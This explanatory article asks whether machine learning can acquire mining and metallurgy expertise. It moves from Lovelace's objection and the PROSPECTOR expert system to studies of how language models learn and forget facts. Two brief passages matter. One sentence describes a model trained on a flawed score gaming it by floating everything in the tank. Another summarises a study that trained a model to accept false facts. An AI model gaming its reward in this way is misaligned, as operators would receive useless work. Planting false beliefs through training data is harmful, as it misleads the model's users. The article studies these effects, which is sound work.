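# Can machine learning systems learn mining, refining and other specialist methods without being programmed with them?

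## What there is to know about mining and refining, and how machines were once told it

Machine learning is a way of building programs whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure fits to data. In the older method, explicit programming, a person works out the facts or steps of a task and writes them into the code as rules. Programmers still build most software this way, from payroll systems to conveyor belt controllers. Chatbots and other recent AI systems mostly use machine learning, and people disagree about how much of a specialist trade they can learn.

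People often object that no machine could mine ore or refine metal unless someone had programmed it to. Some raise this objection against the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, describes a version that might turn the whole earth into paperclip factories. The general form of the objection is much older than AI.

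### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1840 the English inventor Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose mechanical computer that took its instructions from punched cards. Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, published in French in 1842, gave an account of the lectures. Ada Lovelace translated it into English the next year and added long notes. In the last note she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything, and that "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

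Lovelace pointed out that the engine could evaluate a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, as long as someone knew the series of operations. Her main example was the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions in which each can be computed from the ones before. She set out the operations, and the engine, had Babbage built it, could have gone on to compute values that nobody had calculated. So by her remark, a machine can produce new results, but a person must already know the method. Applied to copper, this means that somebody who knows how to smelt must put the steps of smelting into the machine.

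The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted the remark and gave two answers. First, he agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace, who had seen no machine that could learn, had no reason to credit the Analytical Engine with that ability, but this did not mean that the engine lacked it. The engine was a universal computer, so if any machine that works in discrete steps can learn, the engine could imitate that machine, given enough storage and speed. Second, he thought people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, and so see no merit in a machine that only works out consequences.

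In his second answer, Turing suggested writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and educating it. Writing a program by hand that could pass for a person in typed conversation would take so long that "some more expeditious method seems desirable," he remarked. He guessed that such a program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1 billion digits, if they threw nothing away.

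Part of the education could consist of rewards and punishments, which make the behaviour just before them more or less likely to recur. Turing argued that a pupil taught only this way receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher also needs another channel, such as language. He had taught a few things to a machine of this kind, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

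Turing explained how a machine governed by fixed rules can still learn. Learning changes only lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", while the rules for changing them stay as the programmer wrote them. The teacher will therefore often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil. Lovelace's phrase fits ordinary computing well, where a programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but it fits much less well when the teacher cannot say how the machine reaches its answers.

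Turing conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and in 1950 he could point to almost no working examples. His child machine would have no legs, so nobody could send it out to fill the coal scuttle, but he thought the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that a pupil needs only some two-way communication with a teacher. That may be enough for learning conversation, but much of mining is physical work, and how much of it can be taught through communication depends on what miners and metallurgists know.

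### One copper ore, from the hillside to the cathode

Most of the world's copper comes from porphyry deposits, which are very large bodies of rock where hot fluids from cooling magma left copper minerals in small veins and scattered grains. The fluids also altered the surrounding rock in zones. *Constraints on ore vectoring from geochemical fingerprints of porphyry style pyrite* describes this halo of altered rock as a key guide for prospectors, who look in it for minerals such as chlorite and epidote. The halo is useful because many of the remaining deposits lie deep, where drilling is extremely costly.

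Where the signs are good, a rig drills out cylinders of rock called core. A laboratory measures the copper in each length of core, and geologists use those measurements to estimate the grade of every block of ground between the holes. Grade is the share of metal in a material. The ore followed here has a grade of 0.6 per cent, or 6 kg of copper per tonne of rock, which is typical for a large open pit.

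Blasting crews drill a pattern of holes in the pit and load them with explosive, usually ammonium nitrate and fuel oil. They fire the holes in sequence, a few thousandths of a second apart, so that each row of rock breaks towards the space left by the last one. Trucks take the broken rock to a crusher, and mills containing steel balls then grind it in water to grains roughly a tenth of a millimetre across. Grinding frees the grains of chalcopyrite, the main copper mineral in this ore, from the worthless minerals that enclose them, but the grade stays at 0.6 per cent.

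Flotation separates the two. Operators add lime, which makes the slurry alkaline and keeps pyrite, an iron sulphide, from floating. A chemical called a collector sticks to the surface of the chalcopyrite and makes it repel water, and a frother keeps the bubbles stable. Air blown through the tank carries the coated grains to the top in a froth, which spills over the lip as concentrate. A typical concentrate holds 27 per cent copper. Pure chalcopyrite holds about 35 per cent, so sorting its grains can't produce a richer concentrate than that.

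Flotation also loses some copper. Recovery is the share of the ore's metal that reaches the product, and 90 per cent is a reasonable figure for this ore. An operator who skims more froth recovers more of the copper but also collects more waste, which lowers the grade.

A smelter blows the dried concentrate into a furnace with silica and oxygen-rich air. Some of the sulphur and iron burn, supplying much of the heat needed to melt the concentrate at around 1,250 °C. The burnt iron combines with the silica to form slag, which floats on matte, a heavier liquid of copper, iron and sulphur. In a second vessel, the converter, air removes the rest of the iron from the matte and then the sulphur. This leaves blister copper, which is about 99 per cent pure and is named after the marks that gas bubbles leave on its surface as it sets.

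Copper with one per cent impurity is not pure enough for electrical wire, so the refinery treats it a little more in a furnace, casts it into slabs and hangs them in a bath of copper sulphate and sulphuric acid, opposite thin metal sheets. A current at a fraction of a volt dissolves copper from the slab, the anode, and deposits it on the sheet, the cathode. Nickel also dissolves but stays in the bath, while gold and silver fall undissolved to the bottom as a slime that the refinery sells.

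With 90 per cent recovery in flotation and, for simplicity, no losses afterwards, one tonne of ore gives the following amounts.

| Material | Copper content | Mass from one tonne of ore |
|---|---|---|
| Ore, before and after grinding | 0.6% | 1,000 kg |
| Flotation concentrate | 27% | 20 kg |
| Matte | 60% | 9 kg |
| Blister copper | 99% | 5.5 kg |
| Cathode copper | 99.99% | 5.4 kg |

### Four kinds of knowledge

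Much of what the last paragraphs describe is published fact. Textbooks give the copper content of chalcopyrite, the effect of lime on pyrite and the order of the zones around a porphyry, and these are the same in Chile as in Arizona.

Written procedures explain how to do things such as lay out a blast, assay a sample or restart the pumps in the right order after a shutdown. Some are in handbooks, but many are only in a company's own manuals, and a procedure for one furnace can be wrong for the one beside it. Procedures also specify conditions and the order of steps. Someone who knows every chemical in a flotation tank may still add them in the wrong order.

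Another kind of knowledge consists of measurements from a single site, which no general book can supply. The 0.6 per cent came from drill core taken from one hill. So did the hardness of the rock, which determines how long the mill must grind it, and the amount of pyrite, which determines how much lime the operators need. These numbers change as the pit deepens. A metallurgist who knew all the literature but had never seen the assays could not predict how tonight's ore would behave.

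Tacit knowledge is skill that people show in practice but cannot fully write down. For example, a flotation operator glances at the colour and texture of the froth and turns the air down, and a driller hears that the bit has met broken ground. Geologists rely on this sort of judgement when they decide where to look. *Learning and Expertise in Mineral Exploration Decision-Making* makes this point about greenfield exploration, the search of ground that nobody has worked before. Explorers there have few data and must fill the gaps themselves. Even with a better survey instrument, they still have to decide where to survey and how to fit the results into the larger decision.

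Knowledge sometimes moves from one of the four kinds to another. Once a mine points a camera at the froth, part of the operator's skill becomes a measurement, and after an accident some old habit usually becomes a written procedure. But at any given time, each kind is held in a different place (public text, company manuals, databases or people), and anyone who wants to put it into a machine has to get it from there.

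### PROSPECTOR

In the 1970s, researchers gave programs specialist knowledge by asking experts and writing down their answers. Researchers at SRI, a research institute in California, built PROSPECTOR, one of the first expert systems, which were programs that held specialists' judgement as explicit rules. Hart (1979) gave the motive in *Computer-Based Consultation System for Mineral Exploration*: if a panel of highly experienced geologists could examine every prospect, they would plausibly overlook fewer deposits. Nobody can convene such a panel for every prospect, but a program can run wherever there is a computer.

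*PROSPECTOR* (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978) represented each type of ore deposit as a network of inference rules. Each rule links a piece of evidence, such as a certain alteration mineral, to a hypothesis, such as "a porphyry copper deposit lies here". Field observations enter at the bottom of the network, and their effects pass up from rule to rule to the hypothesis about the deposit. The intended user was a geologist in the early stages of investigating a possible drilling site.

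The arithmetic of a rule works in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The expert supplies a likelihood ratio, which states how much more often the evidence turns up where the hypothesis is true than where it is false:

LS = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

When the geologist reports the evidence, the program multiplies:

odds of H after seeing E = LS × odds of H before

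Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 per cent of prospects in a district hold a deposit, and that a certain alteration mineral appears at 60 per cent of the prospects with a deposit and 3 per cent of those without. The likelihood ratio is 60/3 = 20. The prior odds of a deposit are 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 99. Finding the mineral raises the odds to 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/(20 + 99) = 0.168, or about 17 per cent.

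Counting prospects gives the same figure. Among 10,000 prospects, 100 hold a deposit and 60 of those show the mineral, while 297 of the 9,900 barren ones also show it. So 60 of the 357 prospects with the mineral hold a deposit, or 17 per cent. The mineral is twenty times as common at deposits as at barren prospects, but deposits are so rare that the odds are still about five to one against a prospect with the mineral holding one.

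A second ratio applies when the geologist looks for the mineral and finds none. With the same numbers it is 40/97, or about 0.41, which lowers the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. For uncertain observations, the program interpolated between "present" and "absent".

This fits Lovelace's description, since a person chose the evidence, drew the network and supplied the 20, and the machine did the multiplication. Her point about the Bernoulli numbers also applies, because the program could reach a conclusion about a hill that none of its makers had considered.

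PROSPECTOR is best known for one such conclusion. In a short background note to the paper by Hart and colleagues, SRI states that the program predicted a previously unknown molybdenum deposit in Washington State. Writers usually identify it as Mount Tolman. A deposit does exist there. Lasmanis and Utterback (1995), in *The Mount Tolman porphyry molybdenum copper deposit, Ferry County, Washington*, place it 64 km south of the town of Republic, inside a composite body of granitic rock. But SRI developed the program itself, and in its note it does not name the site, give drilling results or say how much geologists already knew about the ground.

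Some later accounts credit PROSPECTOR with a large part in discovering an ore body, which is more than SRI claimed. The program worked on observations that geologists had collected, and only drilling can establish that ore is there. One success is also not enough to calculate a success rate, which would require knowing how many of the sites the program rated highly turned out to be barren. It seems fair to accept only that explicit rules once pointed to mineralisation that people had missed.

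### Why the rules came slowly

To build such a model, an interviewer, called a knowledge engineer, asked a geologist what a good prospect looks like. The interviewer turned the answers into a network and asked for two numbers for every rule. They then ran the model on deposits that the geologist knew well, compared its assessment with the geologist's own, and looked for the rule that caused the difference.

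Much of the trouble was tacit knowledge. An expert who recognises a promising outcrop at a glance may give incomplete reasons, or reasons that only occurred to him when someone asked. Also, few geologists have ever counted how often a mineral appears at barren sites, so a ratio of 20 might as easily have been 8 or 50. A ratio of 8 would change the 17 per cent in the example to 7 or 8 per cent, and a ratio of 50 would change it to 34 per cent.

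The rules also interact. Multiplying one ratio by another is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once it is known whether a deposit is there. Two minerals produced by the same hot fluid are not independent, and a program that treats them as if they were counts the same clue twice. A model with 100 pieces of evidence contains 4,950 pairs, and people had to notice which pairs were not independent.

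The finished model was also narrow in scope. Hollister (1983), in *Can Computer Models Aid Exploration*, reported that porphyry deposits vary so much in their minerals, structure and host rock that they alone required three distinct programs. A later version for the IBM PC added models for massive sulphides, vein uranium, tin and river gravels, and somebody had to write each one. *Prospector II* (1994) describes a successor that suited regional surveys better and represented deposits more flexibly, but the geologist still had to enter the findings and choose which deposit models the program should consider. All of these models were for exploration only, and contained nothing about processing the ore, such as how to run a flotation tank.

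### What people write in a learning system, and what they do not

A short program can compute the likelihood ratio of 20 without an interview, by counting cases in records of several thousand prospects that give the minerals found at each and the result of drilling. The programmer writes the instruction to count, but the ratio comes from the records and changes if they change. It is a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

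Larger learning systems go much further. In PROSPECTOR, a person still decided which evidence mattered and how the rules connected. In a neural network, the usual form of learning system today, people specify a general pattern of arithmetic with millions or billions of parameters. Training sets the values of those parameters, which determine which features of the data count and how they combine. Nobody enters the values by hand, and usually nobody can say what any one of them stands for. Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would be largely ignorant of its inner workings in this way.

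A language model is a learning system that people train to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses an enormous quantity of general text. At each position the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the training program computes a penalty of −ln p. Suppose a passage on flotation runs "lime keeps the pyrite from" and the next token is "floating". If the model gave "floating" a probability of 0.05, the penalty is 3.0; if it gave 0.5, the penalty is only 0.7. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. The code contains no mention of lime or pyrite, and it would be the same for a passage on any other subject.

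Two further kinds of training commonly follow. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. A metallurgist who writes those answers does something close to what the experts interviewed for PROSPECTOR did, except that he gives worked cases and can leave out his reasons. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score, and the training program adjusts it to score higher. For a simulated flotation tank, the score might be recovery, with a deduction whenever the concentrate falls below 25 per cent copper. These scores are Turing's rewards and punishments. As he pointed out, they carry little information, which is one reason developers usually pretrain a language model first.

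People therefore still design the architecture, which is the pattern of arithmetic through which the parameters act. They write the training objective, either a penalty on bad predictions or a score for good actions, and they choose the data. They also decide which tools the finished system may use, such as a search engine, a calculator or a connection to a plant's control room. Each of these choices shapes what the system can learn. A model whose training data contained nothing about metallurgy would have little basis for answering questions about matte, and one trained on a score that ignored grade could learn to float everything in the tank.

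Lovelace's objection still partly holds. A model that learns from text depends on people who knew the method, such as the metallurgist who wrote the sentence about lime, even though none of them gave it to the machine as an instruction. The objection is weakest where a system learns from measurements or its own trials, since it may find an air valve setting that no operator had tried. Even these systems usually have explicit programs around the learned part. For example, an engineer wrote the interlock rule that stops a grinding mill when its bearings lose oil, and plants have good reason not to replace it with a learned one.

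## How facts from text enter a language model

A language model acquires facts during pretraining as a by-product of predicting text. The training program has no separate step for storing facts, and the text has no labels showing which words state facts.

### One training step

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The usual collector for copper sulphides is xanthate." Xanthates are sulphur compounds that flotation plants have used for about a century. Many models would split "xanthate" into two or three tokens, but for simplicity we treat it as one.

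After the word "is", the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(xanthate) = e^(score of xanthate) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose the model gives "xanthate", the correct token, a probability of 0.10. The penalty, usually called the loss, is −ln p, or 2.30. The training program then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes when one of the model's numbers changes slightly. For the correct token's score, the gradient is p − 1, or −0.90, so a higher score would lower the loss. For a wrong token's score, the gradient equals that token's probability. If "lime" has a probability of 0.30, its gradient is +0.30, so its score should fall.

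Because the model computes its scores afresh for every sentence, the program has to change the parameters that produce them. It works out the adjustments by tracing the gradient back through the arithmetic. The model also uses many of those parameters when it processes "collector" or "copper" in other sentences, so an adjustment made for one sentence can change predictions in others.

If the probability later reaches 0.60, the loss is 0.51 and the gradient is only −0.40, so the correction gets weaker as the prediction improves. If the other scores stay the same, the score of "xanthate" must rise by 2.60 to raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.60, because the odds increase from 1/9 to 3/2, a factor of 13.5, and ln 13.5 is 2.60. One training step normally produces a small part of that rise, because it averages the gradients from a whole batch of text, often a million tokens or more, and almost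 none of that text is about flotation.

### How small updates add up and fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts through this process. They resumed pretraining on unfinished 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training text, and mixed in extra passages. These passages described invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so the earlier training text could not have contained them. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical words, and some ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between appearances.

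The researchers measured the log probability that the model gave to a short target phrase after each training step. It jumped soon after each exposure (one occurrence of a fact in the training text), then fell as training moved on to other material. The jump was largest when the test sentence was copied exactly from the passage, smaller when it was a paraphrase, and smallest when the model had to combine several sentences of the passage. With repeated exposures, the gains built up faster than they faded.

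Suppose, as an invented example, that each exposure adds 0.25 to the log probability of "xanthate" and 0.15 of that fades before the next one, for a net gain of 0.10. Raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.60 requires a total gain of ln 6, or 1.79, so the model needs 18 exposures. Without fading, it would need eight. If the exposures are so far apart that the whole 0.25 fades each time, the probability never reaches 0.60. Real gains are less regular, and Chang and colleagues found that the first exposure to a passage had the largest effect.

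They also found that forgetting followed a power law, meaning it was fast at first and then gradually slowed. Larger batches reduced forgetting. They suggest that the balance between gain and decay explains why models do badly on rare facts. This is plausible, but their repeated passages came back every 100 steps, whereas a rare fact in ordinary training text might come back after many thousands.

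The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. Longer pretraining on general text doesn't seem to make a model quicker at picking up a new fact, since even versions trained on 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens showed no clear difference.

### How many exposures a fact needs

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured recall after far more than ten exposures to a fact. They mainly studied how facts pass between languages, but they first needed to know how recall grows with exposure. They invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks." For each fact, another language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts in each language, in the style of blog posts, news items, advertisements and forum replies. The researchers mixed these at random, at chosen rates, into the pretraining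 text of models with 360 million parameters. They then tested each fact with five four-choice questions that did not appear in the training text.

In English, accuracy rose from 34 per cent with no exposures to a peak of 96 per cent. Most of the gain came in the first 300 exposures, and accuracy levelled off at around 1,000. The starting score was higher than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, probably because some questions hinted at their answers.

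These are the best available numbers for exposure counts, but they cover a narrow case. The facts are simple pairs of a thing and an attribute, and picking an answer from four is easier than producing it. The researchers also trained 7-billion-parameter models, but they plotted this curve only for the small ones, and they ran each setting once. Spacing also matters, because the gains can fade between exposures. A 360-million-parameter model trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, and 1,000 texts of 20 tokens each make up about three millionths of that. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so the same 1,000 exposures would be much further apart.

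There is some evidence of a similar flattening in a larger model. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 40 false facts. The model then treated the facts as true at a rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The rate may have levelled off so low because false facts conflict with what the model learned before. An obscure but true fact about flotation would conflict less with that earlier learning.

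### The plateau before the first facts

A model may go through a long stretch of training without learning any individual facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this in models trained on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, an employer and a university subject. A program wrote the biographies from 25 sentence templates per attribute, holding back five of the 25 for each person for testing. Most of the models had 44 million parameters.

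The models first learned general statistics. If there are 100 equally common university subjects, a model that has learned the list but nothing about any person gives each subject a probability of 1 per cent, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. Performance quickly reached this level and stayed there for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The models began to connect individual people with their subjects only after that.

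During the plateau, the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens feed into a prediction, shifted towards the person's name. The plateau ended once this mechanism was in place. To test whether this caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model while forcing it to use attention patterns from a model already past the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

Similarly, a model might learn that "The usual collector for copper sulphides is" should end in the name of a chemical long before it learns which chemical. Common facts can help a model get past this stage. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, probably because the models built the mechanism on the frequent names and reused it for the rest. If the imbalance was too great, the models fitted the frequent names too closely and did worse.

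Zucchet and colleagues saw the same stages in models of up to 400 million parameters. They expect similar plateaus in training on natural text, but this is speculation.

### Rare facts in real training text

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and the text it was trained on. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

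The researchers also looked for the number of documents that best separates the facts the model recalls from those it misses. For English, this cut-off was 108 documents, and it classified 82 per cent of the facts correctly. Predicting success every time would do almost as well, because the model answered about 80 per cent of the English questions correctly. Of the roughly 215 facts that the cut-off misclassified, only seven were below it and recalled, while the rest were above it and missed. A document count is also a rough measure of exposure, since a page can mention both France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital.

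Smaller models show an even sharper drop for rare facts. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on English Wikipedia. For facts that appeared at least 1,024 times by the researchers' count, the models chose the right answer from a list 79 to 89 per cent of the time. For rarer facts, they were right 26 to 33 per cent of the time.

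How often a fact appears in the training text only partly determines whether a model learns it. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, traced mentions of people, places and things through the training of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Between checkpoints, the largest model learned 8 per cent of the facts that occurred ten times or fewer and forgot 5 per cent of those that occurred more than 1,000 times. Among the more frequent facts, the ones it answered correctly were more likely to have appeared in passages that gave both names in full rather than using words such as "he" or "the team". This is only a correlation, but it may mean that facts in technical manuals are harder to learn, because manuals often use phrases like "the reagent" and "this mineral".

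Two studies disagree on whether larger models learn rare facts better. Christoph and colleagues found that their larger models did better on rare facts but no better on common ones. Gottesman and colleagues found nearly the opposite: size helped on facts that occurred in at least 100 pieces of text and made little difference on rarer ones. Different tests may explain some of the disagreement, because partial knowledge can help a model choose from a list but not complete a sentence. Neither group trained a model with more than about 1 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the far larger models that companies sell.

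The formula of chalcopyrite is on many web pages, while the xanthate dose that worked on one company's ore may be in a single report. These studies suggest that a model will recall the formula but probably not the dose.

### Why varied wording helps

If the fact about xanthate always appears in the same sentence, the model can lower its loss by linking "xanthate" to any word in that sentence, including "usual". When many different sentences state the fact, they share only the relevant cues, such as the mineral and the chemical's role.

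Experiments support this, although repetition has one advantage. Chang and colleagues found that identical copies of a passage produced bigger jumps in recall than paraphrases, but the models also forgot them faster, and by the end of training both had improved recall by a similar amount. With paraphrases, though, the models did almost as well on a reworded test sentence as on an exact copy. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeated statements with a mixture of restatements, questions and implications. Models trained on repeated statements did worse when they had to apply a fact, combine it with another or reason about what would follow if it were different.

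Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied the limits of this effect in very small models. They used 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens, and ten kinds of surrounding sequence. A model could learn a fact perfectly in one kind of sequence and still fail to produce it in another, and in some set-ups no amount of extra training fixed this. More variety usually slowed learning, so a moderate amount worked best in short training runs. The models had four layers and an artificial vocabulary, so the result shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is in practice.

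The amount of variety needed for ordinary text is uncertain. Gaber and colleagues report that earlier work with artificial biographies found five rewordings sufficient, but they themselves used hundreds to come closer to natural text. A common fact gets this variety because many people write about it in their own words, but a fact that appears in only one handbook doesn't, even if the training text contains many copies of the handbook.

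### How much a model can hold

If a large model ran out of storage capacity, it might lose specialist facts however often they appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity. They randomly generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, so they could calculate how much information the text contained. A university subject drawn from 100 possibilities carries log2 100, or 6.6 bits. A birth date carries 16.0 bits, a birth city 7.6, a university 8.2, an employer 8.0 and a pronoun 1. The working city follows from the employer and adds nothing. The total is about 48 bits per person, not counting the name.

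A trained model's remaining loss indicates how much of this information it has stored. If its loss on a person's university subject averages 0.6 bits, it must hold about 6 of the 6.6 bits needed to specify it. Adding up the stored bits over all the people and attributes, then dividing by the number of parameters, gives the model's capacity per parameter. Models of different sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100.

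At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The 14 billion figure is a prediction based on the ratio they measured with biographies, and real text is much messier than those biographies.

Later estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter and gives 2 to 4 as the likely range. It also cites a more pessimistic 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes. Because the number of passes is limited, that estimate partly reflects how often the model sees each fact.

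A metallurgical handbook of 3 million characters, or about half a million words, contains about 3 million bits of information, since English text carries roughly one bit per character. That is 0.02 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's capacity of 14 billion bits, and the facts without the wording would take up even less. Rarity is a tighter limit than capacity here, because the exposure studies suggest that the model will retain few of the handbook's facts if each appears only once in the training text.

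But a handbook's facts share the model's capacity with everything else in the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, the capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per fact, but only by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 exposures. Starting from 1 bit per parameter, a 20-fold loss would leave the 7-billion-parameter model about 350 million bits. That is still enough for more than 100 such handbooks, but it would have to cover every other subject as well as mining.

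Adding a special token to the start of each useful passage reduced the loss in stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token acted like the name of a reliable website. During training, the model came to store more from passages with the token, although nobody had told it which source was useful. Keeping the source's name with each document might therefore help a model learn from a geological survey's reports.

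### Facts learned in one direction only

The sentence about xanthate trains the model to predict "xanthate" after "copper sulphides", but not the reverse, because "copper sulphides" comes first in the sentence. A model could therefore complete "The usual collector for copper sulphides is" correctly and still fail to complete "Xanthate is the usual collector for".

Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. They trained models on invented statements that named a person and then gave a description. When they supplied the description and asked for the name, the correct name was no more likely than a random one. The problem also appeared in GPT-4, one of the largest models at the time. It could usually name the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, but it named him much less often when asked who her son was.

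A model can learn to recall a fact in both directions if its training text states the fact in both orders. Well-known facts usually appear both ways, but rare ones may not. Zucchet and colleagues always put the person's name before the attribute, so they tested recall only from name to attribute.

A model can also learn a fact in one language without being able to recall it in another. Gaber and colleagues trained models on English and Arabic. At 360 million parameters, seeing a fact in the other language helped only 0.9 per cent as much as seeing it in the language of the test, and at 7 billion it helped 5.9 per cent as much. To find the cause, they trained models of both sizes on two copies of English that differed only in having separate sets of tokens, and almost nothing learned from one copy carried over to the other. However, Liu and colleagues found that OLMo answered some questions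 correctly in languages where the fact was rare, apparently because it had learned the fact in English. Most of these facts were about names. Much mining literature is in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and these results suggest that a model questioned in English will recall little of what it learned from that literature in pretraining.

### Why models hallucinate

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis. The arithmetic of the training step makes hallucination easy because the probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 1, so some token is always the most likely, even if the question is about a mineral that was never in the training text. The loss also compares the prediction only with the next token in the text, so it doesn't measure whether a statement is true.

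Zucchet and colleagues tested their models on people who did not appear in the training data. As soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about the unfamiliar people. They were less confident about the unfamiliar people than about the familiar ones, but still much more confident than they should have been.

Training didn't correct this overconfidence because unknown people, by definition, aren't in the training text, so the model was never penalised for confident guesses about them. For an unknown person with 100 possible university subjects, the best a model can do is give each subject a probability of 1 per cent, for a loss of 4.6. If it puts 90 per cent on one subject at random and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss rises to about 6.8. In ordinary pretraining, new names turn up constantly,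 which should correct some of the overconfidence, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to large models.

The training text affects how often a model makes false claims. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers asked models of about 350 million parameters about 500 subjects from Wikipedia, split the answers into single claims and checked each one against the article. OPT-350M, an older model trained on 180 billion tokens, made more claims that the articles contradicted than claims they supported. The researchers' own model, of similar size and trained on about 200 billion tokens of synthetic text, did much better. But they had chosen the 500 subjects from the articles they based that text on, which gave their model an advantage.

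For a mine, the most troublesome cases are rare facts that a model states confidently. A model may have learned from thousands of documents what a sentence about reagent doses looks like, including the units and the usual range, but have seen the dose for one particular ore only once or not at all. It will still produce a number that looks reasonable.

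## How a model learns procedures from text

Metallurgists seldom weigh everything that passes through a flotation plant, but they can easily take samples. They therefore calculate recovery from three copper grades: f for the feed, c for the concentrate and t for the tailings, which is the waste left in the tank. They use the two-product formula:

R = c(f − t) / (f(c − t))

The formula works because all the copper in the feed ends up in either the concentrate or the tailings. If a share m of the feed's mass becomes concentrate, then f = mc + (1 − m)t, so m = (f − t)/(c − t). Recovery is the copper in the concentrate divided by the copper in the feed, or mc/f.

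Suppose f = 0.80%, c = 25% and t = 0.08%. Then m is 0.72/24.92, or 0.0289, and a tonne of feed gives 28.9 kg of concentrate. That concentrate holds 7.2 kg of the feed's 8 kg of copper, so R is about 90.3%.

Perhaps no document in a model's training text gives these three grades with this answer. There are more than 260,000 combinations of feed grades from 0.30 to 1.50 per cent and tailings grades from 0.03 to 0.20 per cent, both in steps of 0.01, with concentrate grades from 20 to 32 per cent in steps of 0.1. But many textbooks and lecture notes show the method with other numbers.

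A model that reproduces the formula has only recalled a fact. To apply it to a new case, the model must match each number to the right letter and do the arithmetic in the right order. It could output the correct formula and still swap the feed and tailings grades, which here would give a recovery of −930 per cent.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

A model that gives the answer "90.3 per cent" might have memorised it or learned the method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to tell which by finding the training documents that most affected a model's answers.

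The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. This is impractical for millions of documents. An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates the change without retraining. Grosse and colleagues scaled it up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

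The estimate compares the gradient of the loss on the model's answer with the gradient of the loss on a training document. If they point the same way, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. In an invented model with two parameters, the answer's gradient is (−0.9, 0.2) and the gradient for a document about recovery is (−0.5, 0.1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47, so training on this document makes the answer more likely. A football report with the gradient (0.1, 0.4) gives −0.09 + 0.08 = −0.01, so training on it has almost no effect.

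The full formula adds a correction:

influence = (answer's gradient) × H⁻¹ × (document's gradient)

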